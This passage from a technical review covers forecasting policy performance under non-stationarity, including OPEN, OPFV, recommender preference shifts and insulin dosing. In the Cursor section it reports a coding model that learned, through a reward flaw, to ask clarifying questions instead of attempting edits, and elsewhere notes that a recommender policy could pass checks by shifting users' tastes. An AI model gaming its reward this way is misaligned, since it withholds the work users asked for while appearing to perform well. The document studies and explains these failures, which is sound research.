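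Data from a longer period would help show whether responses level off or recover. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a year-long HeartSteps trial with 96 sedentary, overweight adults, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm randomizes the walking suggestions. The app also resets each participant's weekly activity goal to 20 minutes more than they achieved the week before, up to 150 minutes. A good week therefore makes the next goal harder, which could also change how the participant responds to messages.

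Habituation violates the premise that the system's actions do not cause the change. A curve fitted while the app sent two messages a day describes how users respond at that rate, and a candidate policy that sends five would make them habituate sooner. When people join a service at different times, the mix of new and existing users also affects the trend. Suppose each suggestion adds 150 steps for users in their first week and 20 for everyone else. If half the users are new, the average effect is 85 steps; if a tenth are new, it is 33. An advertising campaign that brings in new users could therefore change the performance trend even if new and existing users each respond as before.

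Part of the remedy is to measure exposure instead of the date. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, report that the HeartSteps algorithm considers the prior dose of suggestions when deciding whether to send another. Unlike the date, the dose recurs, so a user who has just received a tenth message is in a situation that many earlier users have been in. This works only to the extent that the recorded dose captures what matters. Trella and colleagues treat the burden of treatment as something the system may not observe, and recommend testing algorithms in simulators where that burden grows over time. They stress that these tests must come before a preregistered clinical trial, because changing the algorithm during the trial would put the trial's validity at risk.

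### Preferences that recommendations alter

An induced preference shift is a change in what people want that the system causes. It differs from habituation, which changes how people respond to a message. To measure an induced shift, researchers would need to vary recommendations at random and later observe what people choose when the system is not guiding their choices. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users.

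*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted some of its content. The effects persisted after the boost ended, and categories related to celebrities kept a larger share. The paper attributes this persistence mainly to the recommender, which had learned from clicks during the boost and kept showing similar content. The paper cannot fully exclude the possibility that the boost worked like an advertisement and gave users a new taste.

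These explanations have different implications for a performance forecast. If only the recommender changed, the environment is still stationary, and the performance trend of any fixed policy is flat. If users' tastes changed, those trends have changed too. One way to tell which happened is to show the same randomly ordered items to users who saw the boost and users who did not, and compare their responses.

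People may also discover preferences they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure what she likes and learns from what a provider offers her. What she can learn depends on how the products' features vary together. If every film she sees is both long and violent, she learns how much she enjoys the combination but not whether she likes either feature. A more varied selection would tell her, and her choices might then change abruptly even though her tastes had not. An observer could easily mistake this for a preference change caused by the system. Her learning slows once she knows what she likes, so extrapolating from the early change would overestimate later change.

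Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their opinions from drifting. It draws on surveys in which users report doing this, and on a psychological theory that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If so, a recommender that pushes harder might get less response, and part of its influence would disappear once users cut back on recommended content. A curve fitted while recommendations were gentle would not show this.

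*SimUSER* (2025) simulated how a recommender might shift its users' preferences. Fifty simulated users, each run by a language model, browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. They rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, mainly after page 20, while very different genres generally received lower ratings. Because the users were language models, the result cannot establish how large the effect is in people. It does illustrate a delay that would matter for forecasting, since a log that ended at page 20 would omit most of the change.

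The film example also shows a gap in the safety condition. If watching more action films makes people rate them more highly, a policy that recommends little else will raise its own measured performance. The policy could then pass a comparison with the baseline by changing users' tastes, without serving their original tastes any better.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such influence directly by capping both the total change in a person's preferences over a given period and the change in any single step. Where preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. Suppose visitors who see A and B side by side choose B 50% of the time before a new policy and 30% of the time six months after it starts. If the two items are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance between these choice distributions, which measures how much probability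 has to move and how far, is 0.2. A limit of 0.02 a month would have allowed at most 0.12. Applying the limit to the system's influence requires an estimate of how preferences would have changed without the system, and the paper notes that the right baseline depends on the context.

### Retraining every few hours

Some companies now retrain their systems so often that they hardly need a forecast. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept with probability p, the expected reward is

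0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only if p is above 25%. A small drift can reverse that decision. If programmers become slightly more selective and p falls from 27% to 23%, the model should stop showing the suggestion.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. It works this quickly because its training method, a policy gradient, needs data from the policy it is about to improve, and after each update the old data come from a different policy. Fast retraining also keeps the data recent. If the acceptance rate for some type of suggestion drifts by one percentage point a week, it moves by only about 0.01 points in two hours. Treating the environment as stationary for that long therefore introduces very little error, except perhaps where behaviour varies with the time of day.

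The gradient formula in Jain's account averages over a distribution of user situations that does not depend on the policy. It therefore leaves out changes that the policy itself causes, such as a suggestion's influence on how a programmer works next week. In practice, the reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to show further ones, but these are immediate consequences. If frequent suggestions gradually made programmers less attentive, each update would adapt the policy to their current behaviour without accounting for the policy's effect on that behaviour.

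Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours, in which a new version has to pass a set of tests before it goes live. At one point, the rate at which Composer edited code began to fall sharply because of a flaw in the reward. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Someone looking only at the logs might have concluded that users were asking for fewer edits. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and corrected the reward. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer and users check in only every few hours, which would make it harder to keep up with change by retraining alone.

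### Why the robot keeps running

The robot introduced earlier, which earns 8 a day by walking and 10 by running, is a simple example of the problem. Suppose each day of running reduces all later returns by 5%. The table shows a robot that runs every day and, in the last column, an identical robot that has always walked.

| Day | Return from running | Return if it walked that day | Robot that has always walked |
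|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 9.03 | 7.22 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 8.57 | 6.86 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 8.15 | 6.52 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 7.74 | 6.19 | 8.00 |

On day 6, the running robot earns less than the robot that has always walked. After ten days the runner has earned 80.3 in total and the walker 80, and from day 11 the walker's total is higher. After 30 days the walker has earned 240 and the runner 157.

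A method that assumes exogenous change fits one declining curve to the returns from running and another to the returns from walking. It correctly forecasts returns of 7.35 for running and 5.88 for walking on day 7. For day 20, it forecasts 3.77 and 3.02, wrongly assuming that the decline will continue whether the robot runs or walks. If the robot switched to walking on day 7, the wear would stop and the robot would still earn 5.88 on day 20.

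The safety condition does not prevent this mistake if it covers only the next episode. At any level of wear, running earns more than walking the next day, so a test with δ = 1 would approve running every day without a safety violation. The best amount of running depends on how long the robot will be in use. If its owner plans to scrap it on a known date, the most profitable plan is to have it walk until five days before that date and then run.

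### How OPEN forecasts action-dependent change

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues developed OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains) for such cases. It forecasts a candidate policy's performance from a log that another policy produced, even when the two policies would change the environment in different ways.

The method assumes higher-order stationarity, as described earlier, extended to include the system's actions. Let xᵢ be the candidate's performance in the environment of episode i. In the simplest version, the distribution of xᵢ₊₁ may depend only on xᵢ and the policy that runs in episode i, and this dependence must not change over time. The robot satisfies this assumption because, whatever its condition, a day of running multiplies the next day's performance by 0.95 and a day of walking leaves it unchanged. Exogenous change is the special case in which the policy does not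 affect xᵢ₊₁.

Suppose the robot runs on 20% of days under the baseline and 80% under the candidate, and walks on the rest. With a new robot, running earns 10 and walking earns 8, so the baseline averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 a day and the candidate averages 9.6. The importance ratio for day i, written cᵢ, is 4 if the robot ran that day and 0.25 if it walked, the same values as for the two items on the website.

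The first correction is ordinary importance sampling, which estimates the candidate's performance on each logged day. With a new robot, the estimate is 40 for a day of running and 2 for a day of walking. The average is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6, which is correct.

These estimates decline too slowly for a forecast. Under the baseline, the robot loses on average 0.2 × 5% = 1% of its performance a day; under the candidate, it would lose 4%. The second correction therefore asks how the candidate would have performed on day i + 1 if it had also been in charge on day i. OPEN multiplies the estimate for day i + 1 by the ratio for day i, so that days of running count for more and days of walking for less. The average daily factor becomes

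0.2 × 4 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.96,

which is the candidate's true rate of decline. The correction changes the decision. After 20 days, a forecast with the logged rate of decline gives the candidate 7.9 and the baseline 6.9. With its own rate of decline, the candidate earns only 4.2.

In a real log, nobody knows the factor 0.96, so OPEN has to estimate it by regressing performance on past performance. Ordinary regression fails here because the input is noisy. The candidate's true performance is 9.6, but the estimate for any single day is either 40 or 2. This noise biases the coefficient and, unlike noise in the outcome, doesn't average out with more data. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues derive a formula for the bias, under which the robot's coefficient would shrink from 0.96 to about 0.27. The formula assumes that the errors in the input and the outcome are uncorrelated, but both contain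 the ratio cᵢ. Accounting for this gives a coefficient of about 0.915, which still forecasts poorly, predicting a performance of 1.6 for the candidate after 20 days instead of 4.2.

OPEN removes the bias with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with the error in its measurement. The previous day's estimate can play this role. It contains information about the robot's condition today, but the chance outcome of today's choice between running and walking has no influence on it. The regression has two stages:

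1. Predict each day's estimated performance from the estimate for the day before. This replaces the noisy values with smoother ones.
2. Regress the doubly corrected estimate for the following day on these smoother values.

With one past value and linear functions, both stages combine into a single ratio, where x̂ᵢ is the estimated performance on day i:

θ̂ = Σ x̂ᵢ₋₁ cᵢ x̂ᵢ₊₁ / Σ x̂ᵢ₋₁ x̂ᵢ

For the robot, the expected value of the numerator is 0.96 times that of the denominator, so the bias disappears. OPEN then applies the estimated rule repeatedly, using each forecast as the input for the next.

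The double correction can produce extreme values. Two consecutive days of running on a new robot give a corrected outcome of 4 × 4 × 9.5 = 152, although the average is 9.2. The final version of OPEN therefore leaves the observed returns unchanged and uses the ratios to weight each squared error in the regression. It also uses a better instrument, because single importance sampling estimates were only weakly correlated with later performance. A weak correlation brings the formula's denominator close to zero, which makes the estimate unstable.

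Engineers can leave out both corrections when they forecast the performance of the policy that produced the log, because the past changes already reflect that policy's actions. If they know that the change is exogenous, they can leave out the second correction and avoid the noise it adds.

### Experiments and limits

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated environments. Besides the robot, they simulated a car whose engine weakens the faster it drives, a fleet of four air ambulances serving 34 zones, and a diabetes patient who changes regardless of the system's actions. The ambulance simulation combined both types of change: the number of urgent calls rose and fell for outside reasons, while ambulances became slower the more often the dispatcher used them. In each environment, the methods used a log of 2,000 episodes to predict a different policy's returns over the next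 200. The researchers ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of change. They could check the predictions by copying the simulated environment at the end of the log and averaging the returns from 30 possible futures, which is impossible with real users.

An importance-sampling estimate that ignored change became more biased as the environment changed faster. The Fourier-curve method of Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, which assumes that the system does not cause the change, followed the trends better, but predicted less accurately than OPEN. OPEN did better even in the diabetes simulator, where that assumption was correct. The researchers attribute this to the Fourier curves extrapolating poorly. When the environment did not change, the simplest estimate was generally the best. When it changed quickly, OPEN's errors were sometimes large because its estimates varied so much.

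The logs suited the method. In three of the four environments, the logging policy was an equal mixture of the candidate policy and random actions, so the importance ratio for a single action could not exceed 2. A company's existing policy may differ much more from the candidate, and may never try some of the actions the candidate would take.

OPEN's central assumption can fail, for example, when past performance does not reveal the relevant condition, as with the industrial motor that runs normally until it breaks. Habituation can cause the same problem. Two users may respond equally well to today's message while one is losing interest and the other is recovering after a break, and a forecast based only on today's response would treat them alike. OPEN can use several past values to distinguish a falling response from a rising one, and it used 400 in the experiments. However, the proof that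 its estimates converge to the correct value covers only the version with one past value and linear functions.

Slow effects are even harder to correct for. The method accounts for how one episode's actions affect the next. If a change depends directly on the system's actions in several earlier episodes, each of those episodes requires another importance ratio. Suppose a preference shifts only after ten consecutive days of the same recommendation, and each day's ratio is 4. The ratios multiply to a combined weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a usable estimate would require an enormous log.

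The way the environment changes can also change over time. New motors may wear more slowly than old ones, and users who learn how a recommender works may begin to resist it. A rule estimated from the old log would then forecast incorrectly, for the same reason that a fixed curve does.

Even when the assumption holds, OPEN produces a single number without a confidence interval, so it cannot show that an update meets the safety condition. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues write that using the method as it is in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They acknowledge that practitioners therefore face a difficult choice between OPEN and older methods that provide confidence intervals but assume the environment never changes.

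## Seasonal cycles

A seasonal cycle is a change that recurs with a known period. If a policy's performance repeats every P episodes, then

ρ(π, i + P) = ρ(π, i) for every episode i.

A seasonal cycle repeats over a fixed period, as when sunscreen sells better every summer. The weather and the calendar cause most cycles, so the change is usually exogenous. Drift has no fixed period, and earlier levels need not return, as with item B's fall from 70% to 30%. Many services have both, such as a weekly cycle on top of a slow decline.

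Cycles are the easiest kind of change to forecast because the log already covers the same point in earlier cycles. Next January may closely resemble last January, whereas engineers forecasting drift have to extend a curve beyond anything they have observed. Cycles also suit the fixed-trend assumption, because a yearly sine wave has only three coefficients however long the log becomes. One sets the average level, and the other two set the size and timing of the swing.

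### Thirteen weeks of a yearly cycle

Suppose a policy's weekly click rate is 0.5 + 0.2 sin(2πt/52), where t is the week number. It rises from 0.52 in week 1 to a peak of 0.70 in week 13, returns to 0.50 in week 26 and reaches its low of 0.30 in week 39. Engineers have data for weeks 1 to 13 and want a forecast for week 26.

A straight line fits these data well. It accounts for 95% of the variation and is never off by more than 0.025. With 100 visits a week, each weekly click rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the engineers would probably not notice the misfit. But the line forecasts a click rate of 0.92 for week 26 and an impossible 1.12 for week 39.

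| Curve fitted to weeks 1–13 | Forecast for week 26 (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.63 |
| Straight line | 0.92 |
| Constant and one cosine | 0.90 |
| Constant and two cosines | 0.35 |
| Constant, one-year sine and one-year cosine | 0.50 |

The two cosine-only rows follow the recipe of Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, with the frequencies halved as explained earlier. The log and the forecast horizon together cover 26 weeks, so the slowest cosine happens to have a period of exactly one year, but its peaks and troughs can only fall at weeks 0 and 26, while the true peak is in week 13. Adding the second cosine gives the smallest basis that Chandak and colleagues tried. It fits the thirteen weeks better than the straight line does, explaining 98% of the variation, but its forecast is still off by 0.15.

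The one-year wave in the last row has the right period and can peak at any time, so its forecast is correct when the data contain no noise. With 100 visits a week, its forecast has a standard error of 0.25, because many different waves pass close to the same thirteen rising points but give very different values for week 26. The straight-line forecast has a standard error of 0.07, so it looks much more reliable, but it is badly wrong. After a full year of data, the one-year wave can forecast the same point in the following year with a standard error of about 0.012.

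### What a cycle still requires

A log that covers one full cycle includes a matching week for every future week, but engineers can't tell from it whether the pattern repeats. A rise from January to December could be the start of lasting growth or half of a two-year cycle. To conclude that the pattern repeats, engineers need either data from a second cycle or an outside reason, such as the school year, to expect a particular period.

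The period also has to stay the same. If the cycle in the example took 50 weeks, a forecast with a 52-week period would be two weeks late after one cycle and ten weeks late after five. The largest error would grow from 0.05 to 0.23. Weekly and yearly cycles rarely have this problem because the calendar fixes their length.

A change in amplitude is harder to notice. If the swing grows from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second year, the peak rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the low falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The yearly average stays at 0.50, so an annual report would show no change.

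A safety decision depends on how the cycle affects the gap between two policies. Suppose the policy in the example is a candidate and the baseline earns a steady 0.55. The candidate is better from week 3 to week 23 and worse for the rest of the year. Someone comparing yearly averages would reject the candidate, while someone comparing the policies in week 13 might approve it and leave it running into the autumn. The best plan is to run the candidate from week 3 to week 23 each year and the baseline otherwise.

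A single policy can also perform worse than specialised ones because it has to compromise between seasons. *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Whole-building HVAC Control* (2021) trained heating and cooling controllers for a simulated building using January, July or the whole year. The all-year policy was not the best in either month. A policy that observes the season could in principle avoid this compromise, given enough data from each part of the year.

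### Holidays that move and shocks that break the cycle

Some events recur every year but on different dates. Easter fell on March 31 in 2024 and on April 20 in 2025. Suppose a chocolate shop's website has a click rate of 0.40 in ordinary weeks and 0.60 in the week before Easter. A forecast for 2025 that copies 2024 would place the peak three weeks too early, so it would be 0.20 too high at the end of March and 0.20 too low in the week before Easter.

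It is better to record whether each week is the one before Easter than to add more sines and cosines, which would only reproduce the 2024 peak more sharply on its old date. The week before Easter comes every year, although its date changes. Because it comes only once a year, a five-year log contains just five examples.

A shock such as the 2020 pandemic is harder to predict than a seasonal change because nothing like it appears in earlier cycles. A forecast made in January 2020 from several years of regular data could not have predicted the lockdowns. The smooth-trend methods offer no protection either, as Chandak, Jordan and colleagues do not claim that they are safe when performance jumps.

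The shock also affects later forecasts. Suppose a policy earned 0.70 in April 2019 and 0.30 in April 2020. For April 2021, copying the previous year gives 0.30 and averaging the two years gives 0.50, but if life has returned to normal, the true value is 0.70. Engineers can exclude 2020 from the data, but they then have to judge whether 2021 will look like 2019.

After a sudden permanent drop in performance, an autoregressive rule would continue from the new level. A seasonal version could predict the same drop again a year later if it sets each week's change equal to the change in the same week a year earlier. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues suggest that algorithms for detecting breaks could make their forecasts more robust to jumps, but they did not test this. Such algorithms can also mistake an ordinary seasonal change for a fault.

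### Matching dates instead of fitting a curve

Shimizu and colleagues call their calendar-feature method the Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value (OPFV). It forecasts a candidate's performance at a future time t′ in problems with one decision per episode, such as the two-item website.

Let c(t) be the calendar feature of time t, such as its weekday, its month or whether it is a holiday. OPFV splits the expected reward of action a for a visitor with characteristics x into two parts:

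q(x, t, a) = g(x, c(t), a) + h(x, t, a).

The first part, g, depends on time only through the calendar feature, and h is whatever remains. Since h can be anything, the split itself assumes nothing about the environment. The estimate is

ρ̂(π, t′) = (1/n) Σᵢ { [1(c(tᵢ) = c(t′)) / p(c(t′))] × [π(aᵢ | xᵢ, t′) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ)] × [rᵢ − f(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)] + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ, t′) f(xᵢ, t′, a) }.

The sum runs over the n logged visits. The first factor is 1/p for visits whose calendar feature matches the target's, where p is the share of the log with that feature, and zero for all other visits. The second factor is the usual importance ratio between the candidate policy π and the policy π₀ that collected the data. OPFV uses f, a regression model of the reward, to predict the candidate's reward at the target time, and then corrects that prediction with the model's errors on the matching visits.

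Suppose the website wants a forecast for next Saturday and has 700 logged visits, 100 for each day of the week. As before, the baseline shows A 80% of the time and the candidate shows B 80% of the time. Visitors click on A 30% of the time on any day. They click on B 70% of the time on Saturdays and 40% on other days. Ordinary importance sampling averages over the whole week and gives the candidate 0.41. OPFV gives each Saturday visit a weight of 7 and ignores the rest. Without a regression model (f = 0), its estimate is

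(7/700) × (24 × 0.25 + 14 × 4) = 0.62,

which is correct if next Saturday resembles the logged ones.

Now suppose B is also becoming more popular, and its click rate next Saturday will be 80%, ten points above the average logged Saturday. The candidate will then earn 0.70, but if the regression model predicts only half of this rise, OPFV's estimate is 0.66. A model that is 20 points too high on every date would not add to the error, because the correction subtracts the same 20 points.

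OPFV's bias is the average error in the model's predicted change in reward between the matching logged dates and the target date. If these predicted changes are correct, the estimate is unbiased even when the predicted reward levels are wrong. The log must contain dates that share the target date's feature, and the usual conditions for importance sampling must also hold.

This does not help with drift. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can accurately estimate the remainder at a future time without data from that time or strong assumptions. In their simulations, f is a random forest, which averages logged outcomes and so cannot continue a trend past the end of the log.

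### Choosing how finely to match

Finer features match the target date more closely but leave fewer visits to learn from. Matching next Saturday by weekday uses 100 of the 700 visits. Matching by weekday and hour uses about four, so the estimate would be very noisy.

Finer time features reduce bias only if the dates they match resemble the target more closely. Shimizu and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to fewer dates matching, but that cannot be the reason, because OPFV divides by the share of matching dates, which keeps the average weight at 1. If performance falls by one point a week and the log covers the ten Saturdays before the target, those Saturdays are 5.5 weeks before the target on average. Without a regression model, the estimate is therefore 5.5 points too high, and matching by hour as well would not reduce this error.

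Their procedure computes OPFV's estimate with each candidate feature and chooses the feature with the lowest sum of estimated variance and squared estimated bias. It measures bias as the distance from the estimate with the finest feature, which should be the least biased. But that estimate is also the noisiest, so part of the distance may be due to chance. The candidates can include combinations, such as month with weekday or season with holiday.

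### Tests of OPFV

The main simulation used a log of 1,000 records from one year to make forecasts throughout the next. Each year had eight seasons, and the seasonal part of the reward had the same weight as the rest. OPFV's estimates followed the candidate's true value through all eight seasons of the second year. Its advantage largely disappeared when the seasonal part had a weight of 0.2 or less. OPFV's bias fell as it distinguished more seasons, up to the true number of eight. Distinguishing more than eight only added some variance.

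Shimizu and colleagues describe the remainder as depending on the exact time, but the formula in their appendix makes it depend only on the day of the week. The simulated rewards therefore consisted of two cycles that repeated exactly, with no drift, which made the conditions favourable. In a separate experiment where the mix of users drifted, an extended version of OPFV was the most accurate method.

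They also tested the approach on KuaiRec, a set of viewing records from the video app Kuaishou. They used the methods to learn policies from data for July 5 to August 4, 2020, and estimated the policies' value over the following month. The reward was the time a user spent watching a video divided by its length. Viewing was relatively high on Sundays and low on Mondays in both months.

| Method | Mean value over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
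|---|---|---|
| OPFV, feature chosen from data | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Reward regression, ignoring time | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Curve fitting | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust, ignoring time | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Importance sampling, ignoring time | 1.02 | 0.70 |

Results varied a lot between runs, although Shimizu and colleagues call the improvement substantial. If the runs were independent, OPFV's lead of 0.19 over reward regression has a standard error of about 0.22. The top two methods ranked in the same order under three ways of estimating the policies' value, but all three used the same test data. The log covers one month, which is too short to test for yearly seasons. The result is encouraging for weekly cycles, but it is unclear how much OPFV improves on a simple regression.

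### What the older method can do

The curve-fitting method in the table is Prognosticator, a forecasting method by Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues. Shimizu and colleagues describe it as a method for abrupt change, in which rewards can jump, and list it as unsuitable for smooth change. But the original paper requires performance to change smoothly and excludes jumps. The confusion may come from the notation, since Prognosticator lets the environment change only between episodes.

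Prognosticator can use calendar features, contrary to another claim in the comparison. Its regression accepts any basis functions, and the original paper mentions choosing them using knowledge of the problem. These could include a one-year sine and cosine, or an indicator for each month.

In an appendix, Shimizu and colleagues gave Prognosticator an indicator for each season. The indicators reduced its bias to about the same level as OPFV's and closed roughly half of the gap in mean squared error. Because the logged year had eight periods and eight seasons, this version copied the previous year's estimate for the same season. Its variance remained high because each estimate used only about an eighth of the log. Much of OPFV's advantage over the original Prognosticator therefore came from the calendar features, which either method can use.

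The standard Fourier basis put Prognosticator at a disadvantage in this test. The periods of its waves depend on the distance to the target, so the slowest wave had a period of nine seasons when the target was the first season of the second year and sixteen when it was the last. The rewards repeated every eight seasons, and the basis could include a wave with that period only for the last target.

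### Cooling two buildings

Cooling buildings is a practical use of reinforcement learning in which conditions vary strongly with the seasons. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe live tests at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, their system chose settings for the equipment that chills the buildings' water. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the existing rule-based controllers, which engineers had already tuned.

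The tests controlled well for weather. The two controllers alternated days, so both ran in similar conditions. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This makes the savings credible for the weather that occurred during the tests.

Forecasting the savings for a whole year is harder. Each test lasted three months, as long as the log in the sine-wave example, while the weather was changing between warm and cool. In one test, the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because the system learned from more data, software fixes helped, or cooler autumn weather left more room for improvement. If the weather caused the growth, extending the upward trend into the following summer would be a mistake.

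The breakdown of savings by conditions at least partly supports the weather explanation. The system saved more at low temperatures and low demand than on hot, busy days, when the equipment ran close to full capacity and there was little left to optimize. Engineers could use such a breakdown to forecast seasonal savings. For example, if savings are 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones, a test in which two thirds of the hours were cool would average about 12%, but a summer with only a tenth of cool hours would average 6%.

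Temperature is a better seasonal feature than the month because it remains useful when summer comes early. But the log must cover the temperatures the controller will encounter. In cold weather, some cooling plants switch off their chillers' compressors and use outside air instead, which changes both the available actions and the constraints. A log without cold days contains no data on that mode. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of earlier data, and the rule-based controller had often chosen the same settings, so the data contained little information about alternatives.

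A simulation shows some transfer between seasons. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) trained a controller on April to June for an office in Rome's climate, then tested it on one working week in September. It used 2.7% less energy than a rule-based controller and kept the office comfortable. The paper concludes that the controller generalizes to new seasons only to a limited extent. September in Rome is about as warm as June, so a winter week would have been a harder test.

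The live buildings also changed in ways unrelated to the season. Over months and years, mineral deposits and dirt make chillers less efficient, and a cleaning restores their efficiency at once. Temperature sensors' readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. During the tests, engineers made several changes to the software that carries out the system's commands. Two days with the same date, weather and demand can therefore require different amounts of energy. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far. But each day adds only about 300 records, so the model would need time to adjust after a cleaning or a recalibration.

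## Changing patient physiology

A patient's body, like a cooling plant, has regular rhythms, slow drift and sudden jumps, but it is harder to inspect, and a wrong forecast can injure the patient. Type 1 diabetes is a well-studied example. The immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients must inject insulin or wear a pump. The right dose depends on their insulin sensitivity, how strongly their body responds to a given amount of insulin.

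### One dose, three outcomes

People with diabetes often work out mealtime doses with a simple rule, which Chandak, Jordan and colleagues used as the policy in their simulated diabetes experiment:

dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

The correction factor CF is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The carbohydrate ratio CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120, CF is 50 and CR is 10. Before a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, the dose is

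(180 − 120)/50 + 60/10 = 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 units.

In a simplified linear model, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by CF/CR = 5 mg/dL, so the meal adds 300 and would take glucose to 480 without insulin. The 7.2 units remove 7.2 × 50 = 360, which leaves 120. If sensitivity changes, CF and CR change by the same percentage, but the patient still injects 7.2 units:

| Change in sensitivity | Fall in glucose per unit (mg/dL) | Glucose after the meal (mg/dL) | Dose that would have reached 120 |
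|---|---|---|---|
| −15% | 42.5 | 174 | 8.5 units |
| None | 50 | 120 | 7.2 units |
| +15% | 57.5 | 66 | 6.3 units |

Both errors are 54 mg/dL, but ending up too low is more dangerous. A level of 174 is within the usual target range of 70 to 180, and high glucose does most of its damage over years. A level of 66 is hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness within hours if it gets worse.

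A performance trend can hide this difference. Suppose the reward is minus the distance between the patient's glucose after the meal and 120 mg/dL, and the patient's sensitivity rises steadily over a year from 15% below its original value to 15% above. If the dose doesn't change, glucose after the meal falls by 9 mg/dL a month, from 174 to 66. The reward rises from −54 to 0 in the first six months, then falls back to −54. A straight line fitted to the first six months would predict a reward of +54 at month 12, which is impossible because the reward can't exceed 0. The patient is actually hypoglycaemic by then.

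A heavier penalty for low glucose helps, but averaging can still hide low readings. If every mg/dL below the 120 mg/dL target counts three times, a meal that ends at 66 scores −162. One such meal in thirty lowers the average by 5.4, as much as if every meal ended at a harmless 125.4. Tracking time below 70 mg/dL separately from average reward is therefore useful.

Keeping the old dose does not protect the patient either. In this example, it causes hypoglycaemia by the end of the year, even though it never counts as a safety violation.

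### Variation within a day and between days

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually infer changes in insulin sensitivity from how much insulin an automated system delivers. That amount also depends on food, activity and the system's algorithm, so it is only an approximate measure of sensitivity.

*Diurnal Pattern of Insulin Action in Type 1 diabetes* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2013) reports a study that gave 19 people identical laboratory meals at 7 am, 1 pm and 7 pm, in random order over three days. Average insulin sensitivity did not differ significantly between meals (p = 0.34). The paper concludes that the daily pattern was specific to the individual, so an average over patients would not be a good guide for any one of them.

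*Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents* (Hegab, 2022), a larger study, did find a common pattern. Its 93 patients, aged 6 to 18, needed larger correction doses in the morning than later in the day. They were younger than the participants in the smaller study, and were observed in everyday life, without standard meals. The two results can both be true if patients tend to need more insulin in the morning but individuals often depart from that pattern.

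Insulin delivery can vary widely even at night, when people are not eating. In *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements*, Castagna, Lepore and colleagues (2025) studied 55 adults over 770 nights. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of hourly insulin delivery between midnight and 7 am exceeded 63% in every participant. This probably overstates how much the participants' insulin needs changed, because a pump that alternates between zero and two units an hour to meet a steady need of one unit has a coefficient of variation of 100%.

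Totals over longer periods are less sensitive to this switching. In *Variability of insulin requirements over 12-weeks of closed-loop insulin delivery in adults*, Ruan, Thabit and colleagues (2016) studied 32 adults at home. Insulin delivery varied by 31% from night to night, by 22% between daytime periods and by 17% between whole days. On individual nights, participants received from about half to three times the amount in their earlier pump settings. A forecast of daily totals would therefore miss much of the variation at night, when a sleeping patient may not notice hypoglycaemia.

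In the mealtime example, a 14% rise in sensitivity is enough to cause hypoglycaemia. If the 17% variation between days came entirely from sensitivity and followed a bell curve, such a rise would occur on nearly one day in four. The true figure is lower if some of the variation came from people eating more on some days than on others. Ruan and colleagues had no records of meal composition or physical activity, so they could not separate these causes.

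Ruan and colleagues found that overnight insulin needs averaged 31% more than the pump settings, even though experienced professionals had adjusted those settings every week. They suggest that fear of hypoglycaemia may have stopped the professionals from raising the dose further.

The size of the variation depends on the patient group. *Young children have higher variability of insulin requirements* compared age groups among 114 participants and found that the coefficient of variation at night was 10.7 percentage points higher in young children than in adults. A dosing policy that is safe at adult levels of variation may therefore be unsafe for a young child.

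### Exercise, illness and hormones

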